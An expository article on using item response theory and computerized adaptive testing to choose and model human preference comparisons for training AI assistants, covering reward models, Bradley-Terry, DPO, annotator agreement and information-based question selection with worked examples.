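# Item response theory and adaptive testing for eliciting human preferences for AI

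## Preference data, item response theory and adaptive testing

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests and questionnaires. Each model gives the probability of an answer based on a property of the respondent, such as skill in algebra, and properties of the question, such as its difficulty. Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) uses these models to choose each question based on the answers so far, so that candidates skip most of the questions that are too easy or too hard for them. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 and lists the GRE, the GMAT and the SAT among the exams that use it.

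Developers of AI assistants also ask people large numbers of questions. They show someone two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train a language model on the answers. The answers are expensive and people often disagree about them, so developers have reason to choose their questions carefully and to model the people who answer. The textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) covers a basic IRT model, how to train language models on preferences, and how to choose informative questions, all in one course.

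### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further on good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that training rarely stops there because good written answers are slow and expensive to produce, and qualities such as tone or politeness seldom have a single correct answer. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the stage of training that uses these judgements.

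Preference data consists of comparisons, in each of which an annotator says which of two AI responses is better. The annotator may be a person or a language model that developers use as a judge. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

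Annotators often grade how much better one response is than the other. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on this kind of training, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Almost all developers reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

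The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference data that gives a response a numerical score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a layer that puts out a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another are the difference of their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses,

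P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, an annotator should choose A with probability 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of a score. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices move the scores most.

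The reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues describe proximal policy optimization (PPO) as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for this. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its version at the start of this stage. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce poor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

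Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same penalized objective, which has an exact solution: the best language model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward of a response as

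r = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can fit the language model to the choices directly. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to the starting model and lowers that of rejected ones. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry model and its single score per response, and it learns from the same comparisons.

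### What the labels cost and how far they agree

Lambert (2025) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, and in some cases over ten dollars per prompt. The same judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. According to Lambert's lecture, a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and buyers discard much of the first batches while they work out with the vendor what data they want.

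*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) gives one reason for caution about choosing a language model judge just because it is much cheaper. In the study, 87 people made about 1,000 judgements comparing pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries. In each pair, only one response drew on stored facts about the person. Where people had a clear preference, a language model judge picked the same response 59.6% of the time, and it favoured the personalized response much more often than they did. This result fits the description in Lambert's textbook of human data in general as high in noise and low in bias. The noise is the harder of the two to remove, and it has more than one source.

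Some of the variation in preference judgments is between people. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts, all with a master's degree or higher, judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. If every panel had exactly three judges, that rate would mean a two-to-one split on about 43% of the pairs. The pairs were hard by design, because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each query. Agreement is also low in ordinary chat data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured it with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.268 in the MultiPref dataset and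 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

People also don't always give the same answer when they judge a pair twice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and changing an answer to "about the same" counts as not repeating the choice. Still, this suggests that two annotators with identical tastes would sometimes disagree.

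The usual remedy is to collect several answers to each comparison. Lv and colleagues took a majority vote. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, has three to five annotators per comparison. It averages the three answers that agree best, and excludes the comparison from reward-model training if even those three differ widely. Both methods multiply the cost of annotation. Neither takes into account who gave which answer, although some annotators may be more careful than others, or may want different things from an assistant.

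### Item response theory

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem. The Force Concept Inventory, for example, is a physics test with 30 multiple-choice questions on Newtonian mechanics. Counting right answers works well enough when every student answers the same 30 questions. But if one student gets 18 right on an easy set and another gets 18 right on a hard set, their scores aren't comparable.

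IRT deals with this by placing students and questions on one scale. A student's position is a latent trait, which is an unobserved quantity, such as ability or taste, inferred from answers. Its usual symbol is θ (theta). Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, commonly set the scale so that the average in some reference population is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A question, or "item", has a position on the same scale, its difficulty b. In the Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, the log-odds of a correct answer are ability minus difficulty:

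P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A question's difficulty is the ability at which a student answers it correctly half the time. A student with ability θ = 1 is half a unit above a question with difficulty b = 0.5 and answers it correctly with probability 0.62. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that the formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a person and a question in place of two competitors.

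Under the Rasch model every question separates strong students from weak ones equally well. Real questions differ in this: a confusingly worded one may trip up good and poor students almost alike. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, a slope that sets how sharply the probability changes with the underlying difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If the question above has a discrimination of 2, the same student's chance of answering correctly rises from 0.62 to 0.73. A weaker student with θ = 0 has a chance of 0.27, so a single answer does much to distinguish the two students. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances would be 0.56 and 0.44, and a single answer would do very little to distinguish them. A three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter, the chance that someone with very low ability still picks the right option.

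Calibration means estimating the parameters of questions from earlier answers, before the questions are used in an adaptive test. In *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Hull and colleagues (2024) calibrated the two-parameter model on the answers of 2,712 Japanese university students who had taken the whole inventory on paper.

### The steps of an adaptive test

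An adaptive test starts from a calibrated item bank, a stock of questions whose parameters are already known and stay fixed while the test runs. The computer then goes through a loop:

1. It sets a starting estimate of the test-taker's ability, usually 0, the population average.
2. It chooses the question that promises to narrow the uncertainty most at the current estimate. The standard yardstick is Fisher information, and under the Rasch model it favours the question whose difficulty lies nearest the estimate, where the chance of a right answer is close to 50%.
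3. It records the answer and updates the estimate.
4. It checks a stopping rule, and returns to the second step if the test is not over.

The stopping rule may be a fixed number of questions, as in the physics test, or a target reliability, which is the share of variance in estimated scores that reflects true differences rather than error. Operational tests add constraints to the second step. Yasuda and colleagues had the computer draw questions proportionally from each mechanics topic and limited how often a student could see the same question during a course. Zhuang and colleagues note that the method treats the test-taker's ability as constant throughout the test.

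An imaginary student, Ines, takes an adaptive test with a bank of Rasch questions whose difficulties fall at every half unit from −2 to 2. The computer starts with a normal distribution for her ability, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it first gives her the question of difficulty 0. She gets it right.

Truong and Koyejo give an update rule that combines this starting assumption with the answers and picks the most probable ability. For Rasch questions and this starting distribution, the new estimate equals the number of right answers minus the number that a person of that ability would get right on average. After Ines's one right answer, the estimate is 0.40, because a person at 0.40 would average 0.60 right answers, and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The nearest unused difficulty is now 0.5, so that question comes next.

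| Question | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer at the current estimate | Ines's answer | New estimate | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | right | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 48% | right | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 44% | wrong | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The wrong answer to the third question lowers the estimate, but it reduces the uncertainty just as the right answers did. After three questions, the estimate of Ines's ability is still rather imprecise, as its standard error has fallen only from 1 to 0.76. Even if every question matched Ines's ability exactly, a reliability of 0.80 would take 16 Rasch questions, and 0.95 would take 76. Questions with higher discrimination would reduce these numbers.

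How many questions an adaptive test saves depends on the question bank and the constraints on selection. Yasuda and colleagues simulated a semester with nine adaptive tests of five questions each, with each test starting from the previous one's estimate of the student's ability. These 45 questions measured students about as well as the full 30-question test given at both the start and end of the course. When the researchers also balanced topics and limited repeated questions, the adaptive tests did worse than the full test given twice, and the researchers recommended a larger bank. The simulated students answered exactly as the two-parameter model predicts, so the estimated savings assume that the model is correct.

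### The assumptions

For the model to be right in this sense, four things must hold:

- One latent trait accounts for the answers, a condition that psychometricians call unidimensionality.
- Answers are statistically independent once the latent trait and the item parameters are given, which is local independence.
- The probability of a right answer rises as the latent trait rises.
- The difficulty and discrimination of a question are the same for every respondent and on every occasion.

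Test developers check such conditions against data before they rely on a question bank. For the Force Concept Inventory, Yasuda and colleagues looked for a single dominant component in the correlations between questions. They tested local independence with the Q3 statistic, which measures whether the answers to two questions still correlate after the model has accounted for ability. They also measured how far the model's predictions were from the students' answers. On all three checks, they found the two-parameter model acceptable for their 30 questions.

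## What plays the part of item, respondent and ability

In a physics test, the students are the respondents, the questions are the items, and knowledge of mechanics is the ability. Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, an annotator and a choice, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to the student. There are at least three reasonable answers, which are easy to confuse because the Rasch and Bradley-Terry models are closely related.

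### From the Rasch model to the Bradley-Terry model

In both models, the log-odds are a difference between two parameters, θ − b for a person answering a question correctly and r(A) − r(B) for one response beating another. Ordinary test results also implicitly contain Bradley-Terry comparisons.

In a test, two questions never compete with each other directly. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, shows that they do so indirectly whenever a student gets one right and the other wrong. Suppose that questions 1 and 2 have difficulties b₁ and b₂. Under the Rasch model,

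P(1 right, 2 wrong) = exp(θ − b₁) / D

P(1 wrong, 2 right) = exp(θ − b₂) / D

where D = (1 + exp(θ − b₁)) × (1 + exp(θ − b₂)) in both lines. If we know that the student got exactly one question right, the probability that it was question 1 is the first line divided by the sum of the two. D cancels, and so does exp(θ), which is a factor of every remaining term:

P(1 right, given exactly one right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₂ − b₁)))

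This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the easiness of each question, −b, as its score, and it does not depend on the student's ability. For example, if the difficulties are 0 and 1, a student with ability 0 gets only the easier question right 37% of the time and only the harder one right 13% of the time. For a student with ability 2, these figures are 24% and 9%. For both students, if exactly one answer is right, the probability that it is the answer to the easier question is 0.73. Students who get both right or both wrong provide no evidence about which question is harder.

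Paired comparisons remove the person's influence in a different way. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose 1927 model of comparative judgement is closely related to Bradley-Terry, remarked that a judge in a generous mood sees a little more excellence in both handwriting samples being compared. The generosity raises both impressions equally, so it doesn't affect which sample the judge picks as better. Andrich concludes that tests eliminate the person through statistical conditioning, while paired comparisons do so through the design of the experiment. Both methods let researchers scale the items without assuming anything about how ability or generosity varies in the population.

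Andrich supports this with a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough (1978). People from four communities responded to descriptions of events that require change in one's life, and 51 of the descriptions fitted the Rasch model. Two groups of students then compared five of these events in pairs. The two methods gave equivalent values after an adjustment for the arbitrary zero and unit of each scale, but five events is a small test. Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, also objected to the theoretical argument, on the grounds that the equivalence depends on an unstated, restrictive assumption about the people who answer that is probably seldom true.

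Andrich also left personal taste out of the derivation, reasoning that people are unlikely to have personal preferences among test questions, but they certainly have them among AI responses. A rater's generous mood cancels out when they compare two responses, but a preference for short answers doesn't if one response is shorter.

### Three ways to map a test onto preference data

**Scaling the responses.** Developers who train an ordinary reward model want to know how good the responses are. The annotators serve as measuring instruments, and each may be slightly biased. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions this requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has one true utility for a given prompt. An annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the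 two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks A is the Bradley-Terry probability.

In this derivation, each annotator would give the same answer every time, and the randomness comes only from which annotator the developer happened to ask. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula follows if the randomness comes from the act of comparing. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether people disagree with each other or with their own earlier answers.

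Calibration is also harder than in a test, where thousands of students may answer the same question. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and each model had appeared in over 26,000 on average. One comparison is too little data to estimate each response's score separately, so a reward model has to predict the score from the text.

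**Testing the annotator.** The annotator is the respondent, the comparison is the item, and choosing the better response is the right answer. Ability is skill at telling better responses from worse ones, and a comparison is difficult if the two responses are close in quality. The Rasch model needs adjusting because it gives a person of very low ability almost no chance of a right answer, whereas someone who picks at random is right half the time. One solution is to add a guessing parameter of one half. Another is to multiply the difference between the two responses' scores by the annotator's discrimination, which is zero for someone who picks at random.

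**Measuring taste.** The annotator is again the respondent, but the latent trait is what the annotator likes. Andrich (2002), in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, illustrates the difference with coffee. If a researcher asks which of two cups is sweeter, the answer shouldn't depend on how much sugar the taster likes. If the researcher asks which cup the taster prefers, the answer depends on which cup is closer to the taster's ideal amount of sugar, called the "ideal point".

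A little algebra shows how such a choice becomes a test item. Suppose that a person's ideal is θ spoonfuls, that cups A and B contain x_A and x_B spoonfuls, and that liking falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. If the difference in liking gives the log-odds, then the log-odds of preferring A are

(x_B − θ)² − (x_A − θ)² = 2(x_A − x_B) × (θ − (x_A + x_B)/2)

This is the two-parameter logistic model, with A as the sweeter cup. The "difficulty" is the midpoint between the cups, and the discrimination is twice the distance between them. A choice between one and three spoonfuls therefore tests whether the person's ideal is above or below two. Psychologists also use dominance models, in which a higher level of the trait always makes a person more likely to endorse a statement. *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* reports that both kinds of model can measure people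 accurately from choices between statements.

The wording of the instructions affects which mapping is suitable. Asking "Which response is more accurate?" is like asking which cup is sweeter, while "Which response would you rather receive?" is like asking which cup the taster prefers. Annotators can read "Which response is better?" either way, so two people working on the same dataset may be answering different questions.

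### One comparison under each mapping

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A gives a time and advises cooling the egg under the tap. Response B gives the same time and adds two paragraphs on egg size, altitude and fridge temperature. An annotator called Marta chooses A. The table uses invented starting assumptions to show what a developer could learn from her choice.

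| Mapping | Starting assumptions | What Marta's choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the responses | A's score is equally likely to be one point above B's or one point below it. | The probability that A has the higher score rises from 0.50 to 0.73. |
| Testing the annotator | Cookery editors have judged B better. Marta is equally likely to be careful, which means agreeing with the editors 90% of the time, or to be guessing. | The probability that Marta is careful falls from 0.50 to 0.17. |
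| Measuring taste | On a scale of detail, A is at 1 and B is at 3. Marta's ideal is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. | The probability that Marta's ideal is 1.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.88. |

A developer who knows none of these things in advance can't tell from one answer whether A is the better response, Marta was careless, or Marta likes short answers. Separating these explanations takes several annotators for each comparison and many comparisons for each annotator. The distinction matters for training because an ordinary reward model will give the short answer a higher score for everyone, even if Marta chose it because she likes brevity.

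### The missing answer key

A test question has a correct answer. In the Force Concept Inventory, physics determines which answer is right, whatever the students think. Some comparisons also have a correct answer, such as the one about the South African president, where only one response named the right person. The egg question has no correct answer to which response is better, because both are accurate and people differ in how much detail they want.

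Testing annotators therefore requires a reference standard. Developers can pay experts for verdicts, or they can use the annotators' own consensus. Anthropologists have worked on the second approach since the 1980s, because they often question people about a culture without knowing the answers themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presented a model that estimates each informant's knowledge and the correct answers at the same time. Batchelder and Romney returned to the subject in *Test theory without an answer key* (1988).

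This is possible because people who know the answers agree with each other more often than people who guess. Suppose that three people answer a long list of yes-no questions, and each tosses a coin when they don't know. The first two know 80% of the answers and the third knows 20%. The first two will agree with each other on 82% of the questions, and the third will agree with each of them on 58%. Someone who saw only these three agreement rates could calculate how much each person knows. The calculation assumes that one person's knowledge and guesses are independent of another's, and that the same answer is right for everybody.

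The last assumption is the doubtful one for preferences. If seven of ten annotators prefer short answers and three prefer long ones, the three will disagree with the majority whenever length decides the choice. A model with a single answer key counts those disagreements as errors, however carefully the three read, so its ability estimate partly measures how closely an annotator agrees with the majority. Expert verdicts avoid this problem only if the experts judge something other than their own taste.

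When a test measures taste, its items have no correct answers. The latent trait is a position on a scale, such as how sweet someone likes their coffee, and neither end is better, so the word "ability" doesn't fit.

### An early use with chatbots

In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) were the first to apply IRT to chatbot evaluation. They treated a pair of chatbots as the student, rather than an annotator or a single response, and a prompt as the question. A pair's "ability" was the difference in quality between its two chatbots. This is a form of scaling the responses, except that the scores belong to whole systems.

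Crowd workers saw a prompt and one response from each of two chatbots, and picked the better response or declared a tie. Usually three workers judged each of the 200 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the votes for one chatbot from the votes for the other, which gave a grade between −3 and 3. They fitted an IRT model for graded answers, in which each prompt had its own difficulties and discrimination.

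Sedoc and Ungar tested whether fewer prompts would be enough. They set aside one of 20 pairings of chatbots, chose the prompts that discriminated best in the other 19, and used those prompts to measure the pairing they had set aside. They repeated this for each pairing. The standard error with 100 chosen prompts was the same as with all 200, but it was significantly larger with 100 random prompts. The best prompts also depended on the chatbots. "my name is david . what is my name ?" could expose a weak system, but telling two good systems apart took a harder prompt, such as a question about the purpose of being intelligent. In a second set, which had 1,000 prompts, using only 150 caused a negligible loss of accuracy.

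The standard errors come from the fitted model, so the main result concerns precision and doesn't establish that the shorter test ranks chatbots correctly. The test also wasn't fully adaptive, because the researchers chose the prompts before the new pairing began rather than after each answer.

Sedoc and Ungar didn't model individual annotators, because that would have required many more judgements from each person. But they removed workers whose choices weren't significantly and positively correlated with the other workers' choices, discarding about 7% of the annotations. In effect, they tested the annotators against the consensus before they scaled the chatbots.

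### The Rasch model in a current textbook

The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses the Rasch model mainly to measure taste. Its *Glossary* keeps the terms used in testing and defines U as a person's ability and V as an item's difficulty. The slides on choosing questions apply the same model to a user who reacts to one item at a time. The log-odds of a positive reaction are U + V, where V is now the item's appeal, the opposite of difficulty. The slides still call U the user's ability, although it measures how readily the user reacts positively to items in general.

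Comparisons can't reveal this number. If a user's liking for two responses is U + V₁ and U + V₂, the difference is V₁ − V₂, and U cancels just as the generous mood did in Thurstone's example. To learn about a user from comparisons, a model needs tastes that affect the two responses differently. The textbook next replaces the single U with a vector of tastes, multiplied by the features of each response. A user who puts a high weight on brevity then gains more from a short response than from a long one, so that weight no longer cancels when the two are compared. The slides apply this version to comparisons, and later apply the same methods of choosing questions to DPO.

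## How to measure what one comparison can tell

A developer choosing among thousands of possible comparisons needs to estimate how much each answer would help before paying for it. Educational testers do this with Fisher information, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a parameter. The calculation is simplest for a single test question, and applying it to comparisons between AI responses requires one important change.

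### The information in a test question

Suppose a student with unknown ability θ answers a Rasch question correctly with probability p. The log-probability of the student's actual answer is log p if the answer is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. Fisher information depends on how steeply this log-probability changes with θ. If it hardly changes, many different abilities fit the answer about equally well.

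Under the Rasch model, the slope is 1 − p after a right answer and −p after a wrong one. Fisher information is the average of the squared slopes, weighted by how likely each answer is:

I(θ) = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

In the one-parameter model, the Fisher information from one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. The information is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. In the two-parameter model, the discrimination a multiplies the slope of the log-likelihood for either choice, so the information is a²p(1 − p).

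Information from independent answers adds up, and with enough answers the standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires total information of 4. The table shows how many questions that takes if their difficulties are all equally far from the student's ability.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Questions needed | Information, a = 2 | Questions needed |
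|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 16 | 1.000 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 20 | 0.420 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 38 | 0.071 | 57 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 89 | 0.010 | 405 |

A small mismatch between a question's difficulty and the student's ability barely increases the number of Rasch questions a test needs, but a mismatch of 2 more than doubles it. Highly discriminating questions greatly reduce the number needed when their difficulty matches the student's ability, but they do worse than ordinary questions when it is far off, because almost all students at that distance give the same answer.

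The standard errors in Ines's test come from the same sum. The starting assumption that abilities have a standard deviation of 1 contributes 1 unit of information, and her three questions contribute 0.72, so her standard error after those questions is the square root of 1/1.72, or 0.76.

If people can't guess, the best question is one they have a 50% chance of getting right. If they can guess, some right answers don't reflect ability, and the best question is easier. *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) gives a formula for the best difficulty in that case. For an annotator who is tested on comparisons with known answers and can guess right half the time, the best comparison is one the annotator gets right 81% of the time. Even that comparison has an information of only 0.09, so a standard error of 0.5 takes about 44 comparisons, instead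 of 16 without guessing.

### From one ability to several weights

If the only unknown is the difference between two responses' scores, a comparison of them also has information p(1 − p). But developers want each answer to improve the score estimates for other responses too, including ones nobody has compared. The simplest model that allows this makes the reward a weighted sum of the response's features, so the unknown θ is a list of weights, one for each feature.

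Let x be the features of response A minus the features of response B. The log-odds of choosing A are θᵀx, which means each weight times the matching entry of x, added up. The slope for each weight is the same 1 − p or −p as before, multiplied by that entry of x. The information is therefore a matrix:

I(θ) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

where xxᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of x.

Suppose the two features are detail and friendliness, and A is one point higher on both, so x = (1, 1). An annotator who chooses A may value detail, friendliness or both. The choice gives information about the sum of the two weights but not their difference. A comparison with x = (1, −1), where one response is more detailed and the other is friendlier, gives information about the difference.

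The matrices add up over comparisons, together with a starting matrix for whatever the developer assumed beforehand. Call the total Λ. Its inverse, Σ, is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, and it describes an ellipsoid of plausible values around the estimate. Statisticians have several ways of turning the matrix into a single number to optimize:

- **A-optimal design** minimizes the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the variances of the weights.
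- **D-optimal design** maximizes the determinant of Λ, which makes the volume of the ellipsoid as small as possible.
- **E-optimal design** maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, which reduces the uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends D-optimality for reward models, partly because computing the determinant doesn't require inverting the information matrix. D-optimality also ranks comparisons the same way if the developer rescales a feature, for example by counting length in characters instead of words.

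A short formula gives the gain from one more comparison. Write w for p(1 − p). The new comparison changes the information matrix from Λ to Λ + wxxᵀ, and

det(Λ + wxxᵀ) = det(Λ) × det(I + wΣxxᵀ) = det(Λ) × (1 + w xᵀΣx)

Here I is the identity matrix. The first step takes out the factor Λ. The second works because wΣxxᵀ has only one eigenvalue that can differ from zero, namely w xᵀΣx. Adding I raises every eigenvalue by 1, and a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Statisticians call this result the matrix determinant lemma. Taking logarithms and subtracting log det(Λ) gives

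gain = log(1 + w xᵀΣx)

The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the model's current estimate of the difference between the two responses' scores. A comparison is therefore valuable if the annotator's choice is hard to predict and that estimate is uncertain. The slides of *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use this formula because it needs only one short multiplication per candidate, which is fast enough to choose questions while a user waits.

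### Where the 50% rule fails

In a Rasch test, ability affects every question in the same way, as if x were always 1. The term xᵀΣx is then equal for all questions, so testers can ignore it and choose questions that the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Comparisons between responses differ in x, so the same rule can select a comparison that provides very little information because its xᵀΣx is small.

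A choice between two nearly identical responses reveals almost nothing about the weights. Suppose an annotator sees two sets of instructions for boiling an egg that differ by one comma. They will choose each about half the time, whatever they value in an answer. For a numerical example, let Σ be the identity matrix, so each weight has a variance of 1.

- For the near-duplicates, x = (0.1, 0) and w = 0.25. The gain is log(1.0025), or about 0.0025.
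- For a pair with x = (1, 1) and an 80% chance that the annotator prefers A, w = 0.16. The gain is log(1.32), or about 0.28.

It would take 128 comparisons like the first to gain as much as one like the second, even though the first has the "ideal" 50% chance.

Larger differences increase the gain only up to a point. If both weights are about 0.69, the annotator has an 80% chance of picking A when x = (1, 1). When x = (2, 2), the chance is 94% and the gain is 0.37. When x = (5, 5), the annotator almost always picks A, and the gain falls to 0.05. Among pairs whose two differences are equal, the gain is highest when the annotator picks A about 92% of the time.

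The gain also depends on what the developer has already asked. After one comparison with x = (1, 1), a second one like it would gain only 0.22, but a comparison with x = (1, −1) would still gain 0.41, because the first answer gave no information about that direction.

This matters when developers send comparisons to annotators in batches. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that the common shortcut of replacing the logarithm of the determinant with a sum ignores overlap between the items in a batch. In the example above, the shortcut would fill a batch of ten with copies of the (1, −1) pair, because that pair has the highest score on its own. That batch would gain 1.79 in total, while a batch with five copies of each pair would gain 2.21.

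### When the first estimates are poor

Fisher information measures how informative an answer is at one particular θ. The true θ is unknown, so a selection rule must use the current estimate, which may be far off at the start. Chang and Ying argued in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* that selecting items by Fisher information can then be much less efficient than testers assume, and they proposed a measure based on Kullback-Leibler information.

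Kullback-Leibler information measures how well an answer is expected to distinguish two candidate abilities. If a right answer has probability p₀ under one ability and p₁ under the other, it equals

p₀ log(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

when the first ability is the true one. *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1998) applies it to tests that only need to decide which of two or three categories a person belongs to. For two abilities a small distance ε apart, it is approximately the Fisher information times ε²/2, so the two measures agree about fine distinctions. They can disagree about coarse ones.

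Suppose a student's estimated ability is 0 and there are two possible questions. The matched question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and the sharp question has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 2. At the estimated ability, the matched question has more Fisher information, 0.25 compared with 0.18. But if the student's ability is really 2, the sharp question has 0.79 and the matched one only 0.10. The sharp question is risky because it would provide almost no information about a student whose ability is −2.

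The rule that Zhuang and colleagues describe accounts for both possibilities by adding up the Kullback-Leibler information over a window around the estimate. After t answers, the window extends 3/√t on each side. After one answer it runs from −3 to 3, and the sharp question scores 2.8 while the matched question scores 1.9. After nine answers it runs from −1 to 1, and the matched question scores higher, at 0.081 compared with 0.069. As the window shrinks further, the rule behaves more like Fisher information. Xu and Douglas, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing under Nonparametric IRT Models*, likewise report that selection by Kullback-Leibler information or by entropy becomes equivalent to maximum Fisher information in a long test.

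A Bayesian alternative is expected information gain, which researchers in machine learning often call BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". It starts from a probability distribution over θ and measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For each possible answer, the developer calculates how far the entropy of θ would fall, and then averages over the answers. The derivation in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that this is the same as

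expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if θ were known

The second form is usually easier to calculate, and it gives near-duplicate responses an expected gain close to zero. Marta, the annotator in the egg example, was equally likely to have an ideal level of detail of 1.5 or 2.5. She would choose the short answer with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Before she answers, the predicted probability that she chooses the short answer is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If her ideal were known, the remaining entropy would be 0.53 bits, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. For two identical responses, the prediction is also 50%, but it would stay at 50% even if her ideal were known, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

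If the belief about θ is roughly normal, the expected information gain is about half the D-optimal gain, so the two rank comparisons similarly once there is enough data. They may differ early on because D-optimality takes p from the current reward model. Suppose an inaccurate early model puts the probability that A is preferred at 99% when it is really 50%. Then w is about 0.01 instead of 0.25, and the pair looks 25 times less informative than it is, so the developer may never ask for the comparison that would correct the model. Expected information gain averages over other plausible model weights, which reduces this risk if the distribution over them is wide enough. That distribution is hard to compute for a large neural network.

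### What mathematicians have proved

Adaptive selection is circular because choosing good questions requires a good estimate, which itself depends on having asked good questions. It isn't obvious that the estimate converges to the true value.

Chang and Ying proved in 2009 that, under the Rasch model, the ability estimate converges to the student's true ability if the difficulty of each question equals the current estimate. This assumes that questions are available at every difficulty. After n questions, the variance of the estimate is close to 4/n, the same as if the tester had known the ability from the start and asked only perfectly matched questions. With a limited set of difficulties, the estimate still converges, but its variance is larger if the bank has no questions well matched to the student's ability.

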